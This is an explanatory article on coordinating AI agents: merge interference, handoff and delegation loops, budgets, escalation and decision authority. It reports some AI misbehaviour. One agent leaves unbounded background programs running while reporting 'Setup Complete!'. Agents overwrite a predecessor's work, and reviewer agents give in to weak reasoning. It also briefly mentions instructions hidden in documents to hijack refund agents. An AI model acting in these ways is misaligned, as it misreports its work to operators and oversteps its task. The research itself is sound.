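The two kinds of task tended to fail in different ways. In 58% of the failures on contradictory tasks, each agent's change passed its own tests but no combination of the changes worked. Git nearly always reported a conflict in these cases, so an operator would have known about them. In 53% of the failures on complementary tasks, the merge succeeded but the program broke because the two changes used mismatched names, signatures or data formats.

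Even when each parallel agent could use the tests for its own assignment to correct its half, the pair still passed only 38% of the contradictory tasks, while a single agent with all the tests passed 98%.

Working in turn recovered most of the loss with about the same number of tokens, because the second agent could read what the first had written. Six combinations of other models and harnesses showed the same pattern, averaging 19% in parallel and 60% in turn on the contradictory tasks. But working in turn is slower, and in a project with a hundred agents, the last would have to wait for the other ninety-nine.

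It helps an agent to see the other agent's code, but also showing who wrote it can do harm. When the second agent was also given the history of earlier edits, the share of handoffs in which it overwrote its predecessor's work rose from 15% to 30%. The transcripts suggest this happened because agents often compared the labelled edits with their own assignment, took them for failed attempts at it, and replaced them. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same lines as part of the program and built on them. An agent that receives someone else's changes therefore also needs to know what those changes are for.

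### How often clean merges break

These tasks were designed to conflict, so their failure rates don't show how common such conflicts are. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) tries to measure this by comparing real and constructed changes to Django, the website framework. It counts a failed test as interference only if the test passes with each agent's change alone and fails with both together.

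In one example, a service looks up prices. Agent A adds a cache of recently used prices and changes the existing update function so that it removes a price from the cache when the price changes. Agent B, working in its own copy of the code, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing straight to the database. After the merge, someone uses B's function to cut a price from 100 to 80, but the service keeps quoting 100 because B's function doesn't remove the old price from the cache. A's change required every update to do this, and B had no way to know.

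In the constructed tasks, a script changed 12 real helper functions by renaming them, adding a required input or changing what they returned, while an agent on GPT-5.5 wrote code that used the old versions. Interference occurred in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent received a short message describing the completed change, 89 of 108 runs succeeded. A simpler experiment used invented functions. When the script renamed functions or added inputs, an agent that was not told about the changes failed on exactly as many functions as had changed.

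In contrast, real changes rarely interfered with each other. The researchers found 417 pairs of accepted Django pull requests that touched a common file, and had agents write the two changes in each pair separately. Only one of 834 runs showed interference. An earlier count was much higher because of a grading mistake. The researchers had tested each change alone on only its own tests, but the merged program on both sets. If one change by itself broke one of the other's tests, the failure first appeared after the merge and looked like interference.

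The low figure probably understates the problem for unsupervised agents. Developers and reviewers had already made the Django changes compatible, and the researchers had discarded pairs whose original versions conflicted textually. The 97% rate applies only when one agent changes a function that another is currently using. Measuring the ordinary rate would require records of parallel agents' work before anyone reviews or repairs it, which Xia and colleagues name as the next step.

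*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) cites an industrial report in which 16 Claude agents working in parallel wrote a 100,000-line C compiler that can build a bootable version of Linux. (A compiler translates source code into instructions a computer can run.) On such a project, agents with separate tasks can still do overlapping work. Suppose two agents each take a different program that fails to compile, and both failures come from the same bug. A lock on each task would not stop them from rewriting the same part of the compiler. Someone would have to diagnose the failures before assigning them, then divide the work by bug or by part of the compiler.

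### Warnings and plans

If an agent fails because it doesn't know what another is changing, one remedy is to tell it. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) uses a benchmark called NP-Bench to compare a warning with a plan. In the main test, one agent renames an invoice field from `amount`, in dollars, to `amountCents`, in whole cents. Another agent, working from the old version, writes code that adds up invoices. Git merges the two changes without a conflict, but the total is wrong.

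Some runs had no coordination. In others, the second agent received a vague warning that a teammate might be editing the file. In the rest, a planning program acted before the agents started:

1. It takes a list of the files each task will change and the interfaces each task relies on.
2. If one task changes an interface that another relies on, it schedules the first to merge earlier and tells the second agent exactly what the new interface will be.
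3. It lets tasks run at the same time only if they change different files.

Claude Opus 4.8 agents produced a correct merged program in all 15 runs with the plan, but in none of the 15 with the warning and none of the 15 without coordination. GPT-5-Codex succeeded in all five runs with the plan and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in three of five, but neither succeeded without the plan. The warned agents knew that something might change but still wrote code for the old field because they didn't know its new name.

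The plan gave agents both earlier notice and more precise information, so the test can't show which mattered. Muku also built the planner, designed the scenarios and wrote the lists of files and interfaces by hand. On a real project, someone would have to predict those lists before the code exists.

### Declaring changes before writing them

In *Claim Plane*, Nikolaev (2026) tested what happens when a model makes that prediction. The program of the same name asks for a declaration of intended changes before each agent starts, then uses the declarations to decide whether two agents may work at once. The trial used 30 pairs of features from *CooperBench*, which labels half of them as conflicting and half as clean. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the declarations once, and a smaller model, V4 Flash, wrote the code. Each pair ran under four methods with three random seeds, for a total of 360 runs.

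The strict version reserved everything in a declaration and made agents take turns if their declarations overlapped. The flexible version reserved only the definite changes. An agent could claim its possible changes when it reached them, but the program stopped any agent that tried to write outside its declaration.

| Method | All pairs passed | Conflicting pairs passed | Clean pairs passed | Runs in which agents took turns |
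|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, no declarations | 23% | 7% | 40% | 0% |
| Strict declarations | 50% | 60% | 40% | 97% |
| Flexible declarations | 22% | 33% | 11% | 40% |
| Always taking turns | 50% | 60% | 40% | 100% |

Strict declarations more than doubled the success rate, but only by making nearly all the agents take turns, even in 42 of the 45 runs with clean pairs, where taking turns brought no benefit. Nikolaev estimates that the strict version would take 188 seconds per pair, compared with 181 for always taking turns and 134 for working in parallel. On these tasks, an operator would have done as well by running the agents one after the other without declarations.

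The flexible version distinguished the two kinds of pair much better, but it stopped 46 of its 90 runs because an agent tried to change something undeclared. In 45 of the 46, the agent had declared the right file but not the right part of it. A third of these attempts were within ten lines of a declared passage. Programmers often discover what they need to change only once they are changing it, and the program had no procedure for adding to a declaration. These runs were stopped even though the agents had been given the relevant locations from the reference solutions, which ordinary agents would not have. The 30 pairs came from only seven tasks, so the size of the strict version's gain is uncertain.

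Coarser predictions may be good enough to decide which pull requests to delay. Subramanian and colleagues replayed the pull requests of 97 software projects under different schedules. Running everything in sequence eliminated overlapping work on the same file but typically made a project take 167% longer. A model that used only the information available when each pull request opened, and delayed those likely to overlap, typically avoided 92% of the overlaps and made a project take 65% longer. The simulation assumed that agents never changed their behaviour. It also counted only shared files as overlap, so it would not have stopped the agents that wrote the search and the fraud check from working at the same time.

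Another approach lets agents work in parallel but requires interface changes to be reviewed before they merge. In one of Relic's runs, repeated failures at the boundaries between components led the agents to adopt such a rule. Anyone who changed a public interface had to check it against the written specification and supply up-to-date test results before the change could merge. The system applied the rule 211 times to 12 pull requests, 11 of which eventually merged.

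Such a rule works better when a program enforces it. Du and colleagues gave a set of learned rules to new agents on new projects. The agents passed 25% of the test cases without the rules, 35% when they received the rules as text, and 41% when the system also enforced them. The gain from enforcement ranged from one to sixteen percentage points. The shop could similarly block any change to what `find_claims` returns until the fraud check has passed a test on the merged program with a customer known to have claimed before.

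## Handoffs, retries and escalations that never end

If the merged program keeps failing that test, the two coding agents may pass the fault back and forth, each changing its own half to suit the other's last version. Each change can be reasonable even if the work never finishes. Unlike a fraud check that no agent owns and nobody works on, a task caught in this loop can keep agents busy for days. They continue because no agent has the authority to close the task, or because two agents can each reopen it.

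### Four ways a task can fail to end

Suppose a customer wants an $80 refund for headphones that arrived with a cracked case. The intake agent records the claim and passes it to billing. Billing sees that nobody has decided whether the damage qualifies for a refund, so it returns the case. Intake has no authority to judge damage, so it marks the request "complete" again and sends it back. The loop continues because both agents can pass the case on but neither is allowed to decide it. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) retells a story from another source in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill.

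An agent can also delegate its whole task unchanged. For example, an orchestrator asks a research agent to investigate a complaint, the research agent starts a helper with the same instruction, and the helper starts another. The chain can keep growing without anyone doing the research, because every agent is allowed to delegate and none is required to do the work itself. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes this hazard in coding agents.

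A producer and a reviewer may keep trading drafts and objections without ever agreeing. Authority is duplicated here because the reviewer can always refuse, the producer can always resubmit, and nobody can overrule either of them. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tested a writer and a critic on 60 questions that required facts from several documents. When only the critic's approval could end the exchange, it lasted 6.0 rounds on average, the maximum allowed. Stopping at the first draft used 86% fewer tokens and scored slightly higher, though the difference in score could be chance. The agents ran on a small model and the questions had short answers, so a stronger critic might approve sooner and longer work might gain more from revision.

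Agents that argue often agree too soon. Among 456 failed debates with a communication failure, Pitre and colleagues found only five in which agents refused to revise their positions, but 156 in which they let weak reasoning pass or made poor use of strong evidence. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, saw this in a reviewer and a critic that could exchange views on a piece of code up to five times. In one case the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer dismissed it without citing code, and the critic gave in. Qiu and Gill then made the critic either cite code against the review or mark its objection as a concern, which the reviewer had to answer with code. The match with human reviewers' comments rose from 0.46 to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling two agents to continue until they agree can therefore lead to false agreement as well as a loop.

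Agents can also deadlock without locks, which caused the deadlocks in *CoAgent*'s tests. For example, a billing agent waits for the result of a fraud check, while the fraud-checking agent waits for billing to confirm that the customer paid for the order. Neither acts, and nobody has the authority to decide which must go first.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests for deadlock with a puzzle in which five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each needs both adjacent forks to eat, so if all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, nobody can eat. When agents played the philosophers, acting simultaneously and without exchanging messages, they deadlocked in 25% of runs on GPT-5.2 and 90% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players that moved at random deadlocked in 13%. A run counted as deadlocked as soon as the agents held every fork and none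 could eat, even if one of them might then have put a fork down, so the figures don't measure how often agents would have stayed stuck.

One round of messages before each move barely helped Gemini, which still deadlocked in 87% of runs, but with three rounds it had no deadlocks in 20 runs. A rule that even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left also eliminated the deadlocks. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork first, and the one who doesn't get it waits without holding a fork that someone else needs. The rule sets the order in advance, so the philosophers don't have to discuss it.

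### Why a limit on each agent does not limit the path

Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks and found that all of them let developers cap the number of iterations, but none made sure that the budgets of delegated tasks fitted within the budget of the original task.

Retry limits set separately for each agent can multiply. Suppose the orchestrator can attempt a fraud check three times. In each attempt, the fraud agent can run its search three times, each search can call the database software three times, and each call can send its request three times. If the database is down, it can receive 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 requests, although every component has kept to its limit. With *a* attempts at each of *d* nested levels, the maximum is *a*^*d* calls, so a fifth level would raise the total to 243. At 30 seconds per request, the 81 requests would take about 40 minutes. Allowing retries at only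 one level would reduce the total to three requests.

A handoff can also reset the turn count. If the intake and billing agents may each take ten turns every time they receive a case, a case passed back and forth between them gets ten new turns with each handoff.

Several coding agents limit delegation directly. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of their source code, reports that Codex CLI removes an agent's delegation tools at a set depth, while Gemini CLI gives each sub-agent its own turn limit and deadline. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code's sub-agents can nest three layers deep, and up to twenty can run at once by default. A depth limit prevents endless delegation, but the total number of agents can still be large. If every agent started five others, three layers would contain 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 agents. A limit of twenty at a time would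 make the rest wait but would not reduce the total.

### Unbounded loops in 6,549 projects

In July 2026, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, published a search for such loops in 6,549 agent projects on GitHub. All the projects were written in Python with one of eight common frameworks, and each had at least one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. The researchers' tool, IAL-Scan, examines code without running it:

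1. It records every model call, tool call, handoff, retry and limit, including connections that a framework makes behind the scenes.
2. It draws these as a graph and looks for cycles, which are paths that lead back to where they began.
3. It keeps the cycles that an agent can reach and that call a model or tool, or add to the agent's stored text, on every pass.
4. It drops a cycle if a firm limit covers the whole of it. A loop that ends when the model stops requesting tools doesn't qualify, because the model might never stop.

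The scan produced 340 candidates. GPT-5.5 narrowed them to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 by hand, a precision of 91.9%. The 68 loops were in 47 projects.

| Pattern | Loops | Share | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 25.0% | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 23.5% | 11 |
| Multi-agent chat without a turn limit | 14 | 20.6% | 13 |
| Workflow loop without an effective limit | 9 | 13.2% | 8 |
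| Messages that restart the agent | 7 | 10.3% | 2 |
| Runner, delegation or evaluator feedback | 5 | 7.4% | 4 |

The top two rows, nearly half of the total, describe loops that a single agent can get stuck in. For example, when the model in an assistant published by NVIDIA returns an empty answer, the program adds the line "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tries again, with no limit on attempts. Only the chats and some of the loops in the last row clearly need several agents.

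The six false alarms were loops that did have a limit, such as a framework's default of three iterations, but the tool had failed to trace it. IAL-Scan also missed at least seven real loops, which Hou and colleagues found by having GPT-5.5 search in two other ways, once as a coding agent and once by reading files one at a time. They ran these searches only on the 264 projects where the scan had already found candidates, not on the other 6,285, so the total number of misses is unknown. GPT-5.5 also filtered inconsistently, keeping only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed loops in two repeat runs.

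The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, but that figure doesn't measure how often agents loop in use. The scan finds paths with no guaranteed stop but doesn't record whether any run has followed one for long. A model that gives a usable answer on the second attempt leaves the loop at once. The scan counts a busy commercial service and an abandoned hobby project as one project each, and it covers no private code. It also leaves out conversations that stay within a limit but make no progress.

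User complaints show that agents do overrun in practice. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 incidents, reported between 2023 and 2026, in which agents exceeded what their operators meant to spend. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) examines 944 problem reports from 21 projects and distinguishes loops with no valid stopping condition from runs that continue after meeting one. In an example of the first kind, tasks kept repeating and the agent that should have combined the results never ran. In an example of the second kind, ending the conversation at the receiving agent did not stop the program. Neither collection shows how often agents overrun, because people seldom report runs that end normally.

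### Two agents that talked for nine days

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried to start loops on purpose. Their agents ran continuously on separate virtual machines, with email, file access and accounts on the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers spent two weeks looking for ways to make them fail. One test came after a false alarm. An owner had seen two agents replying to each other and shut one down, but later learned that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

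The researchers made four attempts, using agents called Ash and Flux that ran on the model Kimi K2.5:

- Someone asked Ash to watch its files until nothing changed. Ash checked for about three minutes and stopped.
- Someone asked Ash to write the time of each check into the file it was watching, so that checking would itself change the file. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported "Setup Complete!" Asked about doing the same for ten files, it correctly predicted wasted resources, but it left both programs running.
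- Someone asked Ash to compare projects with Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux. Ash worked out what was wrong but did not step in, and Flux resolved the confusion after about six minutes.
- Someone told both agents to answer each other's messages with a thought and a further question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

Neither agent in the nine-day conversation treated the lack of a purpose as a reason to stop. They gave themselves a new purpose, designing a protocol for coordinating agents. The conversation does not show that agents fall into loops by themselves, since the instruction demanded one. The agents used few tokens, under 7,000 a day, because their messages were infrequent. One agent in Ye and Tan's experiments used almost as many tokens in a single run.

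Background programs like Ash's are harder to control because a limit on an agent's turns does not stop them. An operator also needs to give them an expiry time, as with a lease.

### Five rules for ending a loop

An operator can enforce the following rules in the software that passes tasks between agents:

1. Carry a handoff counter with the task. Add one at every handoff, whichever agent makes it, and stop further handoffs at the limit.
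2. Set one budget for the whole path, and take each agent's share out of it.
3. Keep a visited list of the agents that have had the task and what each one added. Don't return the task to an agent on the list unless something has changed.
4. Require every delegation to shrink the task.
5. Name a final decider, who receives any task that reaches a limit, must close the question and may not hand it back.

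With the cracked headphones, the visited list stops the loop at the third handoff, when intake tries to send the case back to billing without the decision about the damage that billing needed. The software instead gives the case to the final decider, a clerk, who must pay, refuse or offer a replacement. The list should not bar every return, because billing may need to send a case back once for a missing receipt.

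The agents should not be able to change these limits. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes limits on delegation depth, cost and the number of irreversible actions that travel with a task. Software outside the agents keeps the count, and each limit can only fall as the task moves along the chain.

Ye and Tan tested a budget on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another testing it. Pairs with a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds used an average of 3,461 tokens, compared with 34,606 for pairs that had no budget and could take six rounds. The budgeted pairs solved 37 problems (53%) and the others solved 42 (60%), a difference that could be due to chance. The budgeted pairs' prompts also told them how much budget remained, so the test can't separate the effect of the budget from that of the prompts or the lower limit on rounds. In another of their experiments, an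 agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software halted it, because the software can count a model call's tokens only after the call ends. Operators should therefore set the limit low enough to leave room for an overrun.

Agents working in parallel can also overspend a shared budget. In Khan's test, they overspent in all 30 runs when nothing protected the balance, and in none of 30 when the program locked it properly.

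A system can also exceed its budget if it wrongly assumes that a timed-out payment won't go through. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* gives an example in which workers A and B may make one payment each. B pays, but the reply to A's request gets lost, so the coordinator gives A's share to B, which pays again. A's request then goes through as a third payment. To prevent this, the software has to keep A's share reserved until it has proof that A's payment did not happen.

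A program can also stop a loop when the work stops changing. Shrivastava's version compared the meaning of successive drafts and ended the exchange after two revisions in a row that barely changed it. It used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. But it would probably not have stopped Ash and Flux, which kept raising new topics. Only a budget or a counter reliably stops a conversation that keeps changing without making progress.

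### Making each delegation smaller

The fourth rule comes from Ehrlich and Blackman, who built it into a coding agent called Volt. Before a sub-agent can start another agent, it must state which work it is handing over and which it will keep. If it can't name any work it is keeping, the software rejects the request with an instruction to do the work directly. The rule does not apply to the top-level agent, to agents that can only read and cannot delegate, or to an agent that splits its work into independent parallel parts.

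Ehrlich and Blackman argue that this rule guarantees delegation will end without any limit on depth, because each level has less to do than the one above. That is true if the task is a list of eight duties and every agent must keep at least one, since there can be at most eight levels. It is less certain when agents describe their work in prose. An agent could keep "final formatting" and delegate everything else, and the next could do the same. The work could then keep shrinking without reaching zero, like the sequence 1, ½, ¼ and so on. Agents could also use the exemption for parallel work to get around the rule, by giving nearly the whole task to one helper and something trivial to another.

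Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation when they evaluated Volt, but they tested it on questions about long texts, which may seldom require several layers of delegation. A depth limit takes almost no work to add and would cover the cases that the rule misses.

### How email and the internet stop loops

Email systems had this problem long before language models. If two people switch on automatic holiday replies, a single message can start an endless exchange between their mail programs. *Automatic E-Mail Responses* (Moore, 2004), a standards document also known as RFC 3834, describes a worse version called "sorcerer's apprentice" mode, in which one message triggers several and each of those triggers several more. Dovetail Software's *Avoid Mickey Mouse Email Loops* (2009) quotes the RFC's basic rule, that an automatic responder must not blindly answer every message it receives. Automatic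 replies should also carry the label Auto-Submitted so other programs can recognise them.

Agents can't adopt the email rule unchanged, because most of their work is answering automatic messages. A narrower version would work, such as never requiring an acknowledgement to be acknowledged.

An old draft of the Auto-Submitted label from the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, included a loop count. The count originally went down, with the sender controlling the loop, but was later changed to go up, with the recipient in control. The same choice arises with agents. A company that runs all its own agents can set a limit at the start and count down. When agents belong to different companies, counting up lets each company apply its own limit.

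Each packet of data on the internet carries a number, called the time to live or hop limit, and every router that forwards the packet subtracts one from it. A router that reduces the number to zero discards the packet and normally notifies the sender. If two routers each have the other recorded as closer to the destination, the packet bounces between them only until its number runs out. Neither router has to detect the loop or interpret the packet's contents.

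A handoff counter can work the same way, except that a task that reaches the limit must go to the final decider, with a record that it stopped unresolved. The sender of a lost packet can usually send it again, but if the shop's software discarded a refund after six handoffs, the customer would be left waiting and no agent would be required to act. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a guide to designing agent loops, similarly recommends naming every way a loop can end and never counting an error as a success.

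### Passing a question to a person

The final decider is often a person, who may be asleep, busy or on holiday. Engineers on call for software failures use a procedure that also suits agents. An alert goes to one named person, who has a few minutes to acknowledge it. If they don't, the alert goes to the next contact on the list.

The shop could page a clerk, wait five minutes, page a second clerk, wait another five, and then page the manager. If each person answers 80% of pages in time, independently of the others, the chance that nobody does is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The real figure will be higher if all three sleep at the same hours.

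As with the shop's list of duties, whoever acknowledges the alert owns the question, and must decide it by a second deadline. The list of contacts also needs an end, because if the manager doesn't answer and the system pages the first clerk again, the escalation becomes another loop. The shop should choose a safe default beforehand, such as holding the refund, telling the customer about the delay and putting the case first in the next morning's queue.

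Agents may escalate too often. Shapira and colleagues found that the agents they studied tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions even when told to act independently, although faults in the scheduling software may have contributed. They also judged that the agents could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence, so an agent that asks often may still fail to ask when it needs help.

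Too many alerts make people less likely to notice the important ones. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue. Bedside monitors sound many alarms that require no action, and staff who hear them all day may respond more slowly, turn down the volume or switch the alarms off. On-call engineers have the same problem with software alerts. They usually address it by paging someone only for urgent problems that person can act on, combining repeated alerts about one fault, and leaving the rest for working hours.

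In an invented example, the shop's agents handle 1,000 refunds a day, ten of which need a person's judgement. Under a cautious rule, the agents escalate nine of those ten and 10% of the other 990, making 108 cases. At four minutes each, these would take a clerk more than seven hours. Under a narrower rule, the agents escalate eight of the ten and 2% of the rest, making about 28 cases and less than two hours' work. If the clerk reads all 28 properly but skims the 108 and spots only half of the nine that need judgement, they catch eight under the narrower rule and four or five under the cautious one.

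The comparison depends on how much worse the clerk reads under pressure, which the shop can measure by planting a few test cases among the real ones. The shop can also make each case quicker to judge by having the agent send the clerk the disputed question, the evidence on each side and the permitted answers. An alarm on a monitor, by contrast, gives little more than a sound and a number.

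## One decision-maker or several

Naming a clerk as final decider stops a loop because only the clerk can close the case. The shop could go further and give every question a single decider, so that no two agents could issue contradictory orders or pay the same refund. But a single decider can miss a problem that another agent would have caught, and the other agents have to wait when it is slow. Organisation theorists have argued about this choice for more than a century, and recent experiments on agents are also relevant to it.

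### One superior for each worker

Henri Fayol, a French engineer who ran a mining company, set out fourteen principles of management in *Administration industrielle et générale* (1916). One of them, unity of command, is that an employee should take orders from only one superior. Fayol thought dual command often arises by accident, such as when a director in a hurry bypasses the foreman and instructs a worker directly, or when the boundary between two departments is badly drawn. The worker then has two sets of orders, and the foreman no longer knows what the worker is doing. But Fayol also allowed two people in different departments to settle a matter between themselves, without going through the top, if their superiors agreed and were told the result.

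Emergency services follow a similar rule, under which each person reports to one supervisor. It is part of the Incident Command System, which Californian fire services developed in the 1970s after wildfires in which many agencies worked side by side with unclear lines of authority. Each supervisor directs about five people. When command passes, the old commander briefs the new one and everyone hears about the change. If several agencies have legal authority over the same incident, their commanders agree on one plan, and a single operations chief gives the orders that carry it out.

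Agents need such a rule at least as much as firefighters do, because the operator's instructions, an orchestrator's request, another agent's suggestion and a sentence in a customer's email all reach an agent as text. The agent then has to work out which takes priority.

### Opposite orders at 36,000 feet

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on both planes. Both were flying at 36,000 feet under Zurich air traffic control. Each carried a collision-avoidance device called TCAS, which first warns the crew of nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, tells them to climb or descend. The two devices coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The times below come from the official German inquiry, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

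| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not notice |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
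| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Neither order was dangerous by itself. If the Tupolev had climbed, the aircraft would have moved apart. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The collision happened because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS.

A copilot with no official role on the Tupolev's flight pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The captain replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The crew's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, which supported the captain. But TCAS works only if both crews follow it. According to the inquiry's report, as quoted by FlightGlobal, its design requires crews to obey such an instruction.

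The BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. Albright (2012) points out in *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937* that American rules already gave TCAS priority. Albright also describes how, 18 months before Überlingen, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board nearly collided after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS. Three months after Überlingen, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller tells them before, during or after its instruction. With 36 seconds left, nobody could have negotiated which order took priority, so the rule had to exist beforehand.

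The same accident shows the danger of having too few people watching. Zurich's second controller had gone to rest, which management had tolerated for years, leaving the other to work at two desks. Maintenance had switched off the collision alert on the controller's screen. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger more than two minutes before the crash and tried to phone Zurich, but couldn't get through. The BFU wanted pilots to have one source of orders, but it also recommended that at least two controllers always be on active duty so that more than one person would be looking for conflicts.

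### Landau's argument for duplication

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau defended overlap in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. Administrative reformers of the time thought it wasteful for two offices to have the same function, but Landau answered that an organisation with no duplication fails whenever any one part fails. Engineers build reliable machines out of unreliable components by adding spares, and he argued that governments could do the same.

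The argument assumes that each of *n* offices fails to act with probability *p* and that their failures are independent, so all of them fail with probability *p*^*n*. If *p* is 10%, three offices all fail one time in a thousand. Each extra office costs about the same as the last and cuts the chance that they all fail by nine tenths.

Landau's calculation covers only failures to act. An office can also act when it shouldn't, and adding offices raises the chance that one of them will. The table assumes that each agent misses 10% of the cases that call for action, acts in 2% of the cases that don't, and makes errors independently of the others.

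| Arrangement | Needed action does not happen | Unneeded action happens |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10% | 2% |
| Two agents, either can act | 1% | 4% |
| Two agents, both must agree | 19% | 0.04% |
| Three agents, any can act | 0.1% | 6% |
| Three agents, all must agree | 27% | 0.001% |

It makes sense to let any agent raise an alarm, since a false one takes up a few minutes of a clerk's time. The same arrangement is worse for payments than it appears in the table, because both agents may correctly decide to pay. If two agents can each pay a valid refund and each independently does so 90% of the time, the customer goes unpaid in only 1% of cases but is paid twice in 81%.

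### What extra guards can do

The political scientist Scott Sagan challenged the case for redundancy in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many people wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan argued that adding guards could make the sites less secure.

Each added guard might secretly work for the thieves, and one such guard can defeat the others. If one guard in a hundred were corrupt, a team of ten would include at least one almost 10% of the time. Similarly, an attacker can hide instructions in a document that an agent reads. If ten agents have the refund tool, the attacker has ten agents to try. The same instructions may also work on every agent that runs on the same model, much as checkers built on similar models miss the same errors.

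Guards may also shirk because they expect colleagues to be watching. Finally, managers may become overconfident and take more risks because of the added protection. The shop would do this if it hired a second fraud checker and then raised the limit for automatic refunds from $100 to $1,000. Even if the second checker halved the number of false claims that got through, each could now cost ten times as much.

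Sagan's objections limit where duplication helps without refuting Landau, who also stressed that the duplicated parts must be independent. A second agent that only looks for fraud and reports it adds few dangers, but an attacker who takes over a second agent with access to the money can steal that money.

### Who could have prevented the outcome

With several decision-makers, it can also be hard to tell which one caused a bad result. In their mathematical work on this problem, Pavel Naumov, Jia Tao and Junli Jiang count an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it could have guaranteed a different one whatever the others did, rather than just made a different one more likely.

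Under this definition, two agents may each have been able to prevent the same harm, in which case they share the blame. It may also be that neither could have prevented it, so neither is to blame. The papers call the first case "diffusion of responsibility" and the second a "responsibility gap", terms that elsewhere refer to bystanders' reluctance to act and to duties that nobody has. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives an example of each. In the first, two factories share a river, and the fish die only if both pollute it. In the second, a clemency board votes on whether to spare a prisoner and the governor then decides, and the prisoner lives only if both support clemency.

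| First agent | Second agent | Two factories | Board, then governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| pollutes / refuses | pollutes / refuses | fish die, both to blame | prisoner dies, neither to blame |
| pollutes / refuses | does not pollute / supports | fish live | prisoner dies, neither to blame |
| does not pollute / supports | pollutes / refuses | fish live | prisoner dies, governor to blame |
| does not pollute / supports | does not pollute / supports | fish live | prisoner lives |

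The shop's double refund works like the river example. The customer is overpaid only if both agents pay, so either agent could have prevented it by not paying. The clemency case is less intuitive, because the board escapes blame when it refuses. The governor might have refused anyway, so the board could not have guaranteed that the prisoner would live. Jiang and Naumov acknowledge a different notion of responsibility, under which each party could be blamed for taking an action that made the execution certain.

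Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, examine how to rule out shared blame when agents act in turn and know every earlier move. Suppose the intake agent can either refuse a refund or pass it to billing, which then pays or refuses. If billing pays a false claim, either agent could have stopped it. To avoid shared blame, the shop must either take away intake's power to refuse or make billing pay every claim it receives. In both cases, one agent decides alone. Naumov and Tao prove that any two such agents can end up sharing the blame unless one of them is the sole decider.

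With three agents, the shop can also let intake choose whether billing or a clerk handles the case, and the chosen one decides alone. Intake cannot guarantee either outcome, so only the agent or person it picked is to blame. Naumov and Tao call this an elected dictatorship, and they prove that every turn-taking arrangement without shared blame has this form.

Agents can share blame even when one of them is a decider, meaning it can force either result. In a simplified model of American lawmaking, Congress is a decider because it can reject a bill or override the president's veto. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override, they share the blame, because either could have made it law. To prevent shared blame, an operator who names a decider also has to remove the other agents' power to settle the same question.

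A secret ballot avoids shared blame without a dictator, but only by leaving nobody to blame, since no voter can guarantee the result. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) extends the analysis to agents that choose at the same time. If everyone knows what happened in earlier steps, somebody is to blame for every outcome exactly when the arrangement is an elected dictatorship. Its example is a nuclear launch that needs the president's order and two officers turning keys at once. All three are to blame for a launch, but nobody is to blame if the missiles aren't launched when the country needs them. By contrast, a dean who can decide a question but hands it to a committee is to blame for whatever the committee decides. The same would be true of an orchestrator that could settle a refund itself but lets its workers vote.

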